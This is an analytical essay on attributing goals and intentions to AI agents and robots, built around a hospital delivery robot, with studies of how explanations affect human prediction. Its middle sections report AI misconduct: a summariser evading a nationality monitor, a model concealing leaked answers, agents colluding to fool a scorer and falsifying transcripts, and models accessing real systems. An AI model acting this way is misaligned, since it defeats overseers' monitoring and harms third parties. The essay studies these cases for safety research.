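Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the scheduler may still intend to send medicine to Ward 9. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a comparison with a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. The sentences may mean nothing when that person says them, but the person still has beliefs and desires. For an agent that controls a robot, the relevant question is whether a goal guides its actions, which an observer can test by blocking corridors or changing orders.

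### Whose intention would it be?

While one copy of the model schedules deliveries, others may be writing poems or playing chess for other people. "It intends to get antibiotics to Ward 9" is plainly not true of all this activity. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews what "it" could refer to in such a sentence.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network with its weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations. |
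| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation may use several machines, and one machine may handle many conversations. |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A service may switch to another model halfway through. |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the model changes | It may be spread over several different models. |
| Character | The persona the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant | It can recur in many conversations, and a prompt can replace it. |

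Chalmers favours the thread. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to agents that each correspond roughly to a conversation. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein worries that much talk of role-play arises because people mistakenly look for a single psychology for the whole model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where even complete notes don't turn the doctors into one person. He thinks the impression of a single partner who persists through the conversation is an illusion.

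Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of the same model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and habits than like two different doctors. Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the transcript connects the steps, because a model stores numerical summaries as it processes each piece of text, and later steps can draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction after 100 pieces of text draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers. They conclude that the virtual instance is a stronger candidate than the thread.

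Keeling and Street attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to the character, which they think the model and the user create together, as players do in a role-playing game. They argue that the character is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because nobody could predict the conversation by calculating what happens in the computers and the user's brain. This account fits a companion chatbot better than it fits a scheduling agent that works for hours without a human partner.

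Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the single run. They had two models reason about a case five separate times and then drew five estimates from each piece of reasoning. Over 30 cases, this gave 750 estimates for each model in each domain. About half the variation among estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. They could usually predict a model's answers better than chance from answers that followed a different piece of reasoning, but their predictions were generally better when they used answers that followed the same piece. A belief therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the run. If the hospital gave the scheduler the same requests again, the scheduler might judge Ward 6 more urgent.

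Other patterns extend over many conversations. Researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved like a broadly "evil" character on unrelated subjects. An explanation limited to one conversation would miss this. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously two further candidates, a character within one conversation and a character that a model produces across conversations. To learn why Ward 9 came first, the nurse needs to know the goal of this morning's run. If the scheduler neglected the same ward every week, the hospital would need to look for something common to all the runs.

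### Can the agent report its own reasons?

Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging about models' reports of their own probability estimates. For the best models, the answer to a single question about probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the model's other answers. If the scheduler's estimate is that Ward 9's case is 80% likely to be urgent, this is probably a good guide to its decisions. But the estimate only reports what the scheduler believes, not why it acted, and the models in this study had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

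Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the repeated runs, estimates that followed the same reasoning resembled each other, so this text does affect the answer. But the considerations it names may not be the ones that mattered. For example, a model could mention urgency in every run and still be responding to the order of the requests.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which a model's text would mislead its reader. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training data rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. Someone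 who read only the summary would see reasons to reject an applicant, but not that the model had chosen its words because of the applicant's nationality.

Smith and colleagues think chain of thought was still a useful guide to complicated deception in 2025 models, because those models struggled to carry out complex plans without writing them down. It is less useful for simple acts that need no written plan. More capable models may also plan without writing, or write in a way that a monitor can't interpret.

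Researchers can sometimes compare a model's answer with its internal activity. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how an early version of that model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to see. It submitted the correct value but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously exact. Patterns that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion and with strategic manipulation were active inside the network. This is stronger evidence of concealment than the answer alone, if the researchers labelled those patterns correctly. The final version did not show this behaviour.

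### Reflex, role-play or deception?

To say that an agent deceived someone is to say that it tried to create a false belief. Smith and colleagues use a scale from research on animals to explain why this is hard to establish. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs in order to make an opponent believe something false. Only the poker player's deception is strategic in the sense that worries safety researchers.

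A single false statement doesn't show whether a model intends to mislead or has only learned a habit. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model is probably responding by reflex, with no particular aim of misleading Alice. One can test for an intention by changing what the other party believes and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that goes on whining when its owner is obviously sceptical has probably only learned a habit.

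A second difficulty is that a model may be playing a role. MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring how often models lie, includes one in which a model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, which the test's definition requires for the answer to count as a lie. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. An actor who says something false on stage is not trying to fool the audience, and Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone either.

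The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini maintained this under ordinary questioning, though strong evidence could make it waver. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that the first instructions changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

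These problems are worse for language models than for animals, because we usually know roughly what an animal wants. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, we can infer that it believes there is food inside. With a language model, both the goal and the belief may be unknown, and many combinations of the two fit the same reply. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the stakes themselves. Another problem is that a model in conversation acts only through its words, so it can't do anything that contradicts them, but an agent with tools can. If the scheduler says that it is treating all wards equally but always serves Ward 9 first, the hospital can compare what it says with what it does.

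### Motives in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 investigators had to explain an attack by OpenAI's tool-using agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

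The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. They therefore set up large joint projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Their false belief still explains what they did, because a reason only has to make sense from the agent's point of view.

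The situation resembles Ward and colleagues' guaranteed-outcome test. The agents carried on after they had the answers, so wanting the answers can't fully explain what they did. Researchers could test the other motive, wanting to learn how the scorer works, in the same way by telling similar agents exactly how it works and seeing whether they stop investigating it.

METR's other evidence came from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The agents wrote this reasoning while they were acting, not afterwards for an investigator. It was consistent with their activity, since by 10 July most of their messages were about ways to trick the scorer. However, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. There was also so much material that METR left much of the analysis to AI systems, which were often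 unreliable.

Some of this behaviour looks like the poker player's kind of deception, because the agents were adapting to what they thought the scorer would notice. For example, agents that had seen an improperly obtained answer sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it, because they expected the scorer to search their records for it.

Individual runs made different choices, so the goals did not belong to the model as a whole. A comment on the LessWrong copy of METR's report quotes a case in which an agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, so they were not concerned only with their own scores.

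Knowing the agents' motive doesn't explain why they were willing to cheat. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The training that made them respond this way is part of what Malle calls the causal history of reasons. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to study both how agents reasoned during an incident and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A developer needs to know about the training runs to know what to change.

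Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents and considers what the models were trying to do. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that fully believed its instructions would not have intended to enter a real company's system. Anthropic concluded that the models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. This is only weak evidence against a secret plan, because an agent that thinks it is doing what its testers want has no reason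 to hide its actions.

Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction about Claude Mythos Preview in April. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's view that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not to achieve a hidden goal of its own. An agent that is reckless in pursuing its task is most dangerous when the task is difficult or the limits are unclear, whereas one with a hidden goal could be dangerous during any task.

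Such inferences are less safe when models suspect they are being tested. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether various instructions looked like ones from real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for instructions from real users. The question may have prompted some of this suspicion. But if a model already suspects a test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it thinks someone is checking, and its bad behaviour may be role-play in a scenario it believes is fictional. In Anthropic's incidents, the models treated real systems as part of an exercise.

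As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues mention varying how obvious the test is and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. The hospital could give its scheduler the same requests twice, once with invented patient names and once with details from an ordinary day. If the scheduler favoured Ward 9 only in the second version, the hospital should not rely on the first to explain the scheduler's behaviour on the wards.

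## Do these explanations help people predict machines?

A nurse may like an explanation, trust the robot more because of it, or use it to predict correctly what the robot will do next. These outcomes do not always go together, and researchers often measure only liking and trust, which a questionnaire can cover. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding measure people's opinions rather than whether an explanation works. This matters when explanations cite intentions, because people can easily accept "it was taking medicine to Ward 6" even when it is false.

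### How readily people see intentions

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. From the movement alone, almost everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid from one another.

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people explain robots' behaviour with the same kinds of explanation they use for human behaviour, including reasons. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, reviews 155 studies of how people attribute mental states to robots. The studies define and measure this attribution in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

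It is often unclear what people mean by such descriptions. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) points out that on Dennett's account, someone can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking it really has them. He also notes that few studies have asked people directly whether they think robots have minds. A nurse who says the robot "wants" to get through the door may not believe it has desires.

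In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) designed a questionnaire to find out whether people understand a robot's behaviour in mental or mechanical terms. A later version, *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, places mental and mechanical explanations at opposite ends of a scale, but acknowledges that they may not be opposites. The explanation "It stopped because its sensor detected a bed, and it wanted to let the bed through" uses both mechanical and mental terms.

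Some evidence suggests that people still treat robots and humans differently. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Brain areas that people use to think about other minds became active only when the partner was human. In another study, people attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to machines.

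### Which explanations of a car do people prefer?

Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people like explanations that mention a purpose. They made 14 short animated videos of a blue car seen from above. In one, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows the ball. The researchers told 54 people where the car was going and showed each of them seven videos. After each one, the participants responded to four requests in their own words:

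- Describe what the car did.
- Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (teleological).
- Explain how the situation influenced it (mechanistic).
- Describe changes that would have made it act differently (counterfactual).

The last three requests produced 986 usable explanations. Another 382 people, who did not know the car's destination, each watched one video and rated 13 explanations of it. The researchers published the explanations and ratings as a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

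People mentioned purposes even when nobody asked for them. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". People also combined at least two modes in 73% of the 986 explanations.

The researchers measured quality by averaging the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail. Explanations written in response to the teleological request scored slightly higher than those written for the counterfactual one (regression coefficient 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Explanations written for the mechanistic request had about the same advantage (0.10).

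The counterfactual explanations were also at a disadvantage, because people were asked how the car might have acted differently rather than why it stopped. They were told that the new actions need not be the best ones. One person wrote that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians, which is a poor explanation of why it stopped and scored 2.13 out of 5.

The raters also judged how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was the best predictor of rated quality, better than how much the explanation said about other road users or the road layout, or how many causes it gave. It predicted quality even among explanations written for the mechanistic and counterfactual requests. However, the same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it high ratings on everything.

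Half of the writers read that the blue car was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only that it was a "car". The wording made no difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much purpose the raters saw in them. For each measure, the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are as willing to ascribe purposes to self-driving cars as to human drivers. But the questions for the raters always described the car as self-driving. The experiment shows that people wrote about both in much the same way, but it does not show whether readers would accept a purpose as readily for a machine as for a person.

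The evidence on trust is weaker. The raters said whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car, not how much they trusted it. Teleological explanations scored 0.04 above counterfactual ones, and the confidence interval included zero. Nobody had to predict what the car would do next, and Gyevnar and colleagues say it remains an open question whether teleological explanations would help with that.

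### Liking an explanation without predicting better

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) tested how well people could predict an app's decisions. Participants first saw 16 of its decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man under the limit would have exceeded it if his stomach had been empty. Others read causal ones, such as "He was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach". Two more groups saw the same cases disguised as decisions about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. All 177 people then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

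They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones, but predicted no better with them. On average, people correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about alcohol and 56% of those about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that counterfactuals improve prediction, but it found no advantage over causal explanations.

In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations now brought their choices slightly closer to the app's decisions overall. They helped more when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, while causal explanations helped more when the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe. In both situations, the explanation that mentioned the bad outcome was more useful.

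Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's decisions, so that it was always wrong. The type of explanation made no difference to how well another 184 people predicted its decisions. Those who saw the alcohol version predicted only 42% correctly, which is worse than guessing, but they were more confident than those who saw the chemical version. They apparently still expected the app to be right, even though they had just seen it make 16 wrong decisions.

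These experiments don't test explanations by intention, because an app that sorts cases has no changing goals to explain. But their last result suggests a risk in taking the intentional stance. A nurse who relies on a robot's purpose to predict it may likewise keep expecting sensible behaviour when the robot is faulty.

### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to work out an agent's goal from other kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 people saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each type by choosing among the four goals, so guessing would be right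 25% of the time.

| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | How well people thought it helped them understand the goal (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A heat map of what on the screen influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

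People did little better than chance at identifying the goal from the next action, yet they thought they understood it almost as well as from the video. Their "very confident" answers based on the next action were right only 21% of the time. With the heat maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Evidently, the agents' networks did not rely on the parts of the screen that people expected to matter for each goal.

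With the next-action explanations, people also chose sensible goals too often. Each goal was correct 100 times, but people chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive, but say this needs more research.

None of these explanations stated the agent's goal, so we can't tell from the study how well stating it helps people predict. Without a stated goal, people could know the agent's next move, or what had influenced that move, and still have little idea what the agent was trying to achieve. The video did best, by showing people more of the agent's behaviour.

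### Announcing the next move

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched clips of a four-legged robot and chose its next action from six options. Without any signal, they chose correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. The robot's posture and gestures raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%.

The text and speech signals gave the robot's next action, as in "TURNING LEFT", so participants only had to match the message to an option. Cohen and colleagues add that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals would work in person. Even so, predictions improved about sixfold with text, but trust in the robot did not differ significantly between signals.

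Such an announcement conveys what the robot is about to do, but not why. A nurse who sees "TURNING LEFT" knows which way to step, but not whether her medicine is coming. If she knows only that the robot is going to Ward 6, she may still walk into its path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. A robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people if it jerks or suddenly changes its route.

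### Puzzle players and fishing boats

The most direct evidence about explaining goals comes from Alshehri and colleagues, whose software guesses an agent's goal and cites the action that best supports the guess. In one study, 65 people watched clips of someone playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to storage places. Everyone saw the software's guess about where the boxes were going, and about half also saw explanations of why it chose that goal over others. Those who saw explanations predicted the player's goal significantly better (p = 0.03, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect).

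They also rated the software as more reliable and safer than the other group did. But the groups did not differ significantly in how predictable they found it (p = 0.18) or how confident they were in it (p = 0.10). Alshehri and colleagues still count this as support for the idea that understanding fosters trust, which seems too strong a conclusion when only two of the four ratings differed significantly.

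A larger study used a harder task. Each of 280 people saw eight maps of vessels that might be fishing illegally, then judged where each vessel was going and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked without the software, and another saw only its predictions. A third also saw the evidence for each prediction, and a fourth saw the evidence and a counterfactual, meaning what the vessel would have done with a different goal.

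People who saw only the software's predictions were worse at judging the destination than people who had no software (p = 0.002). Those who also saw the evidence and the counterfactual did better than those who saw only predictions (p < 0.001), but their advantage over people who had no software was not significant (p = 0.1). The four groups did about equally well at deciding whether to send the coast guard (p = 0.98). Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too demanding, or that the explanations did not suit it.

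The table compares each type of explanation with the predictions alone.

| Outcome | Evidence only | Evidence and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Going wrong about the destination when the software was wrong | More often | No significant difference |
| Going wrong about the destination when the software was right | No significant difference | Less often |
| Trust in the software | No significant difference | Higher on all four questions |
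| Time taken | Longer | Longer |

People who saw only the evidence repeated the software's mistakes more often, yet they did not report trusting it more. A hospital that tested an explanation only with a trust questionnaire would have missed this. People also rated the two types of explanation similarly for satisfaction and completeness, although only the one with a counterfactual improved their use of the software.

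The gain from counterfactuals in the vessel study need not conflict with Celar and Byrne's results, because Celar and Byrne's counterfactuals changed the facts of a case, while those in the vessel study kept the situation and changed the goal. Changing the goal gave people a reason to doubt a wrong prediction. For example, a nurse who learns that a robot would have turned right if it were heading for the charger can check which way it turned.

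### Do such explanations take advantage of people?

Because people see purposes so readily, an explanation that gives one may convince them for the wrong reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues worry that a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may lead people to think of the car as human, which could bias them in ways that are hard to foresee. They also worry that, after an accident, a company could deliberately use such language to draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

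The usual reply is that people will ascribe intentions to machines anyway. If nobody tells the nurse what the robot was doing, she will make up a purpose for it, so it would be better to give her a tested one. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a research review, adds that treating a robot as if it had beliefs and desires may make working with it more efficient and pleasant.

The data support parts of both positions. In favour of the reply, people mentioned purposes in more than a third of their descriptions of the blue car, so leaving purposes out of official explanations would not stop people from thinking about them. People observing the Sokoban players also predicted better when given an explanation of the likely goal. But the brain-imaging results suggest that the habit of attributing purposes is weaker with machines than with people, and an official explanation might strengthen it.

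Adam Waytz and colleagues found in 2014 that ascribing mental states to a self-driving car affected how willing people were to trust it. The vessel study shows that an explanation can lead people to follow wrong predictions, but talk of what a machine "wants" can't have caused that result, because those explanations cited a vessel's movements as evidence and did not present the software as having a mind. The people who judged the Ms. Pac-Man agents were also overconfident, although the explanations they saw never mentioned a goal. Misplaced confidence is therefore a problem for many kinds of explanation, and these studies don't show whether citing intentions makes it worse.

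Finding out would take a different experiment, in which some nurses learned the robot's actual goal, others a plausible but false one, and others only which sensors and rules produced its last turn. All of them would then predict where the robot would go after the hospital blocked a corridor or moved the blue sign, and say how much they trusted it. If the nurses given the false goal were just as satisfied and trusting as those given the true one, but predicted worse, the objection would be right about how people respond to such explanations. The result would also show why the reply depends on testing each explanation against what the robot does, since no one could tell from the nurses' approval which goal was false.

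## What do these explanations add where people and machines share a system?

Most people in these experiments only had to understand or predict one machine. On a hospital ward, nurses, porters and patients also have to act around the robot, often at the same time. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* argues that knowing an agent's intentions helps everyone in such a socio-technical system.

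### The argument from coordination

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's actions usually form a sequence, and an intention summarises the sequence by naming the goal it serves.
2. Anyone who knows the goal can anticipate some of the actions still to come. A porter who knows that the short corridor is blocked can expect the robot in the long one.
3. People and machines that anticipate each other can collaborate better, or compete better. The porter can push a patient's bed through before the robot arrives.
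4. Knowing an agent's goal also helps people notice when it conflicts with what they value. If a self-driving car does not slow down enough in a busy area, it may be putting speed before safety.

The paper supports this with reasoning and examples, not an experiment. It concedes that inferring an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone may not be feasible.

Even an explanation that correctly identifies the robot's goal leaves out its next move, such as whether it will wait for a bed or try to squeeze past it. People may also disagree about whether a goal is bad. For example, a passenger who is late for a train may welcome the car's speed. The paper accepts that observers will interpret the same behaviour differently, depending on their values and needs.

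### Explaining 830 drives

Some of the same researchers later tried to infer intentions from real traffic. Montese and colleagues built a policy graph from *nuScenes*, a public collection of driving recordings. It contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Montese and colleagues used the 830 that had suitable labels and reliable position data.

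The researchers described each moment by 11 features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether a pedestrian or stop sign was ahead. The recordings did not name the driver's actions, so a program used the speed, acceleration and steering angle to label them as braking, turning left and so on. The researchers then proposed safe desires, such as staying in lane or letting pedestrians cross, and unsafe ones, such as driving on past a stop sign. The table shows some of the results with a commitment threshold of 0.5.

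| Desire | Share of time with an intention | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The overall figures are less impressive than they look because most of the attributed intentions were to stay in lane. A car already moving forward in its lane, with no turn coming up, will almost always fulfil that intention, since going straight, accelerating and braking all count.

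A pedestrian at a crosswalk would care more about the 83.6%. In the other 16.4% of cases, the driver was expected neither to brake nor to stop. Montese and colleagues suggest that the driver may have steered around people, or that the people may have been in another lane or directing traffic as police officers. Their graph labels all of these cases "pedestrian nearby", so it can't distinguish a careful driver from a dangerous one. All the fulfilment figures are also predictions from the graph, and nobody checked them against new drives.

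### Did the driver ignore the sign or miss it?

The study's most worrying figure is that the driver supposedly intended to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time. Montese and colleagues define this desire as driving near a stop sign, with no relevant traffic light, and doing anything except braking or stopping. The definition doesn't require the driver to have seen the sign.

In ordinary speech, saying that a driver ignored a stop sign implies that the driver noticed it. Whether the driver ignored the sign or missed it also affects what will happen next. A driver who missed one sign behind a parked truck will probably stop at the next one, but a driver who disregards stop signs probably won't. If the driver is a machine, its engineers could find out which happened by checking whether its software detected the sign, or by putting up a more visible sign and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

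Under this definition, a driver who obeys the law can also count as ignoring a sign. The recordings have two labelled moments per second, so someone who rolls towards the sign for a second before braking "ignores" it at first and then fulfils the opposite desire, to brake or stop near it. This may partly explain why, in the daytime drives, the graph attributed the intention to ignore a sign more often (3.6% of the time) than the intention to stop or slow down for one (2.6%).

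### Who was driving?

Montese and colleagues present their results as explanations of an autonomous vehicle. Caesar and colleagues likewise call the car an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, but don't say who drove it. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), members of the dataset's team, later reported in *nuScenes Revisited* that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously".

The study therefore explained the behaviour of people. It still shows that the method can work from recordings of real traffic, without access to whatever made the decisions. But it provides no evidence about how well the method would explain a self-driving car, which might make quite different mistakes. The graph also merges several drivers into one imaginary agent, though one of them may have braked for every pedestrian and another for few. Caesar and colleagues also hand-picked interesting scenes, so the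 percentages do not describe ordinary driving.

In the night-time drives, the graph never attributed an intention either to ignore a stop sign or to stop for one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's visual system may have been limited, that the sign labels may have been wrong, or that the night drives may have taken place where there were no stop signs. But people were driving, so the car's visual system cannot explain how they drove.

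The definitions also make it unlikely that the drivers behaved differently at night. In any situation near a stop sign, a driver either brakes or doesn't, so one of the two must have a probability of at least 0.5, and the graph would attribute at least one of the intentions. If it attributed neither, it probably contained almost no night-time situations near a stop sign.

### The car that cut in

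In one scene, the driver was moving into a lane on the left when another car cut in without signalling, and the driver braked almost to a halt. The program's explanation was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the intention to change lanes to the left by 0.008. Accelerating to the right, which the driver did not do, had the same chance of producing a much larger increase, 0.411, in the intention to change lanes to the right.

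Montese later returned to this scene and added the desire missing from the list, explaining that the car stopped because it had a strong intention to avoid collisions. She offers this as an example of what the method might produce, not as a new result.

The failure counts against the coordination argument because it occurred when two drivers had to deal with each other. A longer list of desires would only partly fix it, since the graph recorded whether there was a relevant object ahead, which could be a moving car or a traffic cone, but not whether the object was entering the driver's lane.

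### Explaining one car among many

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the other vehicles part of the explanation. Their program, CEMA, explains a simulated self-driving car's action in three steps:

1. It goes back to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which events could have continued, with the other vehicles choosing different goals and routes. The car takes the action in some of these simulations and not in others.
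3. It compares the two groups.

To find the action's purpose, CEMA looks at the things the car's designers reward, such as a short journey, gentle acceleration and no collisions. For each of them it calculates

effect of the action = average result with the action − average result without it

Suppose the car reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average when it changes lanes and in 26 seconds when it doesn't. The effect is −6 seconds, and if no other effect is larger, CEMA's explanation is that the car changed lanes to save time. To find outside causes, CEMA fits a statistical model that uses the other vehicles' behaviour to predict whether the car will change lanes. The behaviour with the most weight in the model, such as the car in front slowing down, becomes the explanation.

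In one example, a car turns left onto a main road without stopping to give way. CEMA explains to the passenger that stopping would have made the journey longer, and that turning was safe because vehicle 3 was stopping. When the passenger asks what would have happened if vehicle 3 had gone straight on, CEMA answers that the car would have slowed down and given way. This answer is especially useful for coordination, because others can learn from it what the car's plan depends on.

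In four simulated scenarios, CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations. It still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues raised one scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave it 180 features to choose from. Its ranking of causes also changed little when they made its predictions of the other vehicles less accurate. People rated its explanations about as highly as the best human-written ones, but none of them drove alongside the car.

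CEMA requires information about what the car's designers reward and a model that can simulate the traffic. In these tests, the planning software that drove the car supplied both. A manufacturer has this information, unlike a cyclist waiting at the junction. Policy graphs need neither, as Montese and colleagues point out, but someone who knows a lot about driving has to choose the features and desires.

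### Results that nobody intended

Even someone who knows every agent's intentions may be unable to predict what will happen when the agents meet. Suppose the hospital buys a second robot to carry linen, and the two robots arrive at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one. One is going to Ward 6 and the other to the laundry, and neither intends to block the corridor. The technician has found that, in this situation, each robot enters at once half the time and waits the other half.

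She still can't tell how often they will get stuck, because that depends on how their choices are connected.

| How the robots choose | One enters, one waits | Both enter and get stuck | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns to go first | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each chooses at random | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both react to the same signal | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The robots' goals and individual habits are the same in every row. To tell the rows apart, the technician needs a graph in which each situation describes both robots. If each robot can be in 50 situations, a pair has 2,500 joint situations and a group of three has 125,000, so she would need far more recordings.

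Traffic jams can arise in a similar way. Every driver intends to get home and to keep a safe distance. When one brakes, the next may brake a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop. Each driver's intention explains why that driver braked, but nobody intended the jam. To explain the jam, we need a mechanism-based account of the traffic as a whole, including how many cars there were, how close together they were and how quickly the drivers reacted.

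### Aims that change and aims that mislead

An agent may also change its aims because of what others do. Montese notes that existing methods for explaining purposes assume an agent pursues one goal or only the most probable ones. In her account of the car that braked, the car first intended to change lanes and stay safe, believing it could do both. When the other car appeared, it put safety first. She plans to work out from behaviour which of an agent's intentions help, hinder or don't affect each other. This would cover one agent's priorities, but Montese and colleagues leave the desires and intentions of other road users to future work.

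People may also change their behaviour once they know what a machine intends. If porters learn that the robot always gives way to beds, they may stop leaving room for it. Deliveries will then take longer, although the robot's policy has not changed. A policy graph from the previous month would give scores that are too high, because it describes how deliveries went before the porters learned this.

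Intentions are harder to infer when agents compete, because an agent may gain by appearing to have a different aim. In one of CEMA's scenarios, the planning software detects that the car in front is slowing down, infers that it will turn right, and changes lanes to avoid the delay. A driver who wanted the car behind to move out of the way could slow down on purpose to give that impression.

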